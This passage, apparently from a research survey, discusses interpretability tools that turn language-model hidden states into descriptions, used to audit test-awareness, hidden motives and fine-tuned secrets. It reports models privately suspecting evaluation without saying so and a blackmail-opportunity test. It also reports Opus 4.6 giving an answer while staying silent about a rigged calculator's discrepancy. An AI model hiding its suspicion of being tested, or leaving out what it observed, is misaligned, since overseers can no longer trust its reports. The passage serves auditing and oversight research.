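Another use is to check whether a model suspects it is being tested, even if it doesn't say so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generated descriptions at 50 random tokens in each response and counted the response as test-aware if any description mentioned an evaluation. In a test of destructive coding, 16% of responses were test-aware by this measure, although Claude never expressed such a suspicion in writing. The rate was 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and below 1% in ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

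These percentages depend on the number of tokens sampled and do not measure how confident the model was. The measure can also miss suspicion. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 an opportunity for blackmail, the descriptions mentioned suspicion less often than the model's own writing did, and did not mention it even for tokens next to a written statement of suspicion.

### False details that help reconstruction

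Descriptions also contain false statements about the input. One description of the carrot couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the input stayed about equally common throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

The training objective helps explain this. For a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a particular chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention. The false detail still points the reconstructor towards the right subject. Deleting false statements related to the text worsened reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false ones. Deleting true statements worsened it most, but the differences were too noisy to use reconstruction as a test of individual claims.

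Broad themes were more often correct than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often correct than isolated ones. Researchers found these patterns by comparing descriptions with the input. They can't check claims about a model's reasoning this way, so the patterns may not hold for those claims. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post for the interpretability site Neuronpedia, Lin and Chanin (2026) call invented claims a significant shortcoming and ask researchers for benchmarks that are hard to game.

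### Oracles that fail on their own training concept

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that training an oracle on a particular fine-tuned model made it worse at reading that model. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to give hints about one of five secret words, including "leaf" and "moon", and trained oracles on the hidden states of these copies. The table shows how often each kind of oracle named the secret word when the models had been fine-tuned only on Taboo conversations.

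| Model used to train the oracle | Correct word |
|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 94% |
| A copy with a different secret word | 71% |
| A copy with the same secret word | 35% |

The differences were smaller for models trained to refuse requests for the secret, which were harder for all the oracles to read. When one model had both "leaf" and "moon" as secrets, the oracle trained on the "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one. The oracle trained on the "moon" model did the reverse.

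The information still reached the oracle. A linear probe could identify the secret word from the oracle's late hidden states far more often than chance, and undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 made the correct answer more probable. Perhaps traces of "leaf" were present throughout the training examples but never helped answer the questions, so the oracle learned to ignore them.

Karvonen and colleagues avoid this problem by training the oracle on the original model and then applying it to fine-tuned versions. That is harder if the auditor has only the final model. An autoencoder could in principle develop a similar blind spot, because the reconstructor can learn to add a component that is the same in every hidden state even if the description doesn't mention it. However, the autoencoder in the hidden-motive test named the motive even though its training started from the model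 under investigation.

### Confidence and correctness

Karvonen and colleagues warn that their oracles often answer with little basis. Torrielli and colleagues measured this using Taboo models with 20 possible secret words. They compared several confidence scores, including a number the oracle wrote, the share of 20 sampled answers that agreed, and the probability of the top candidate when the oracle had to choose from the 20 words.

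The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For example, the oracle for Gemma 2 9B wrote "100" as its confidence almost every time but was right only 22% of the time, which gives an error of 0.78.

| Model | Correct in free text | Correct when choosing from the list | Calibration error: written number | Calibration error: agreement | Calibration error: choice from the list |
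|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The written number also failed to separate right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen3.6-27B, it was higher on average when the answer was wrong.

In almost all the wrong free-text answers, the oracles wrote generic words such as "secret" or "password" instead of any of the 20 words. A list of candidates rules these out. But an auditor looking for an unknown motive has no such list, so agreement between repeated answers is the best available guide, though it requires generating 20 answers instead of one.

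### Does the description come from the hidden state or the text?

The most serious objection is that the model writing the description may add facts from its own knowledge that are absent from the hidden state. Suppose a text mentions the United States and a researcher asks which currency a hidden state represents. The describing model could recover the country's name from the hidden state and supply "dollar" from its own memory. The answer would be correct even if the model under study had never retrieved the currency.

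Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), using six kinds of factual question from earlier evaluations. They tested both LIT and Patchscopes, which inserts hidden states into a model without training it to describe them. As a control, they gave the describing model the original text and the question, but no hidden states. The table shows average accuracy.

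| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

They also trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's hidden states at layer 15. Answering the questions from this imperfect reconstruction gave the same average accuracy as LIT, 0.64. LIT could therefore get its scores by recovering the input text, and these questions can't be used to tell whether it does.

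Li and colleagues then created questions that the text alone could not answer. They fine-tuned the model under study on biographies of invented people, but did not give the biographies to the describing model. When the facts fitted stereotypes associated with a person's name, LIT identified the country of origin in 72% of cases. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, accuracy fell to 3%. With invented countries, foods and games, LIT and Patchscopes both scored zero on every question.

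The reverse experiment gave the describing model invented facts that the model under study lacked. Descriptions that reflected only the model under study would have contained none of these facts. LIT still gave the "correct" answer in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the question. Guessing from a small set of possible answers may account for part of this, but the invented words could have come only from the describing model.

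Scores in the first experiment may have been low partly because the hidden states held little usable information about the facts. In a version with fewer possible answers, a linear probe trained on the same kind of hidden states was right only about 25% of the time.

### Evidence that descriptions can go beyond the text

Karvonen and colleagues repeated the experiment with shuffled facts, using only each person's name as input. Their oracles for open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% without oracle training. The oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 35% correctly. The oracles therefore recovered some knowledge that was not in the text, although most of their answers were wrong.

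Torrielli and colleagues' Taboo experiment has a cleaner control. The oracle received hidden states from the end of user messages such as "Hint me", and these messages were the same for all 20 secret words. Without the hidden states, no method could have been right more than one time in 20, and every oracle did much better.

The best evidence for autoencoders comes from Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They ran a Taboo model and the original model on the same text and subtracted one hidden state from the other, which cancelled out whatever the text contributed equally to both. Descriptions of the difference named the secret word for most of the Taboo models, and the most informative positions came before the user's message. The method was worse than the best existing techniques at identifying models fine-tuned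 to give harmful advice.

These experiments show that descriptions can contain information found only in the hidden states. But the experiments all involve facts or secrets that researchers added by fine-tuning. They don't show how much of an ordinary description reflects what the model computed and how much the verbalizer inferred from the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with access to the full text would probably score well on their five evaluations of the autoencoders. They argue that a description of fewer than 500 tokens can't reproduce the longer texts used in training. However, a verbalizer can draw conclusions from a text without reproducing it. They also argue that a single hidden state gives the verbalizer less to reason from than the whole text, but concede that it could still infer more than the state contains.

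This uncertainty affects the findings about Claude. Some descriptions named the science benchmark GPQA, but the verbalizer might have recognised a GPQA question when Opus 4.6 had not. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic never increased the measured awareness and often lowered it, but that would happen whether Opus 4.6 or only the verbalizer recognised the tests. Steering gives better evidence because it changes Opus 4.6's hidden states directly. On all six evaluations tested, pushing the hidden states towards a direction for "this is a test" raised the measured awareness and pushing them away lowered it, although the push could also have changed what the model wrote.

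In the hidden-motive test, the verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had the same knowledge of reward-model flaws and could have recalled the motive from its own weights. That would still be useful to an auditor, but it wouldn't show that the motive influenced the response being described. Only the autoencoder at the earlier layer named the motive, which is evidence against simple recall if both autoencoders started from the same weights.

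### How far Anthropic relies on the descriptions

In May 2026, Anthropic advised reading descriptions for their themes and confirming important findings with other methods. In one such case, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a calculator rigged to return 492 for a problem whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator, and an attribution graph then showed that features for a number ending in 91 were active before the calculator's result appeared.

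Anthropic also thought natural language autoencoders required too much compute for large-scale monitoring during training, because they generate hundreds of tokens for every hidden state. The company was working to reduce the compute they need and make them more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues planned to use them in pre-release audits to check whether a model's hidden states represent a situation as a possible test when its output doesn't mention one.
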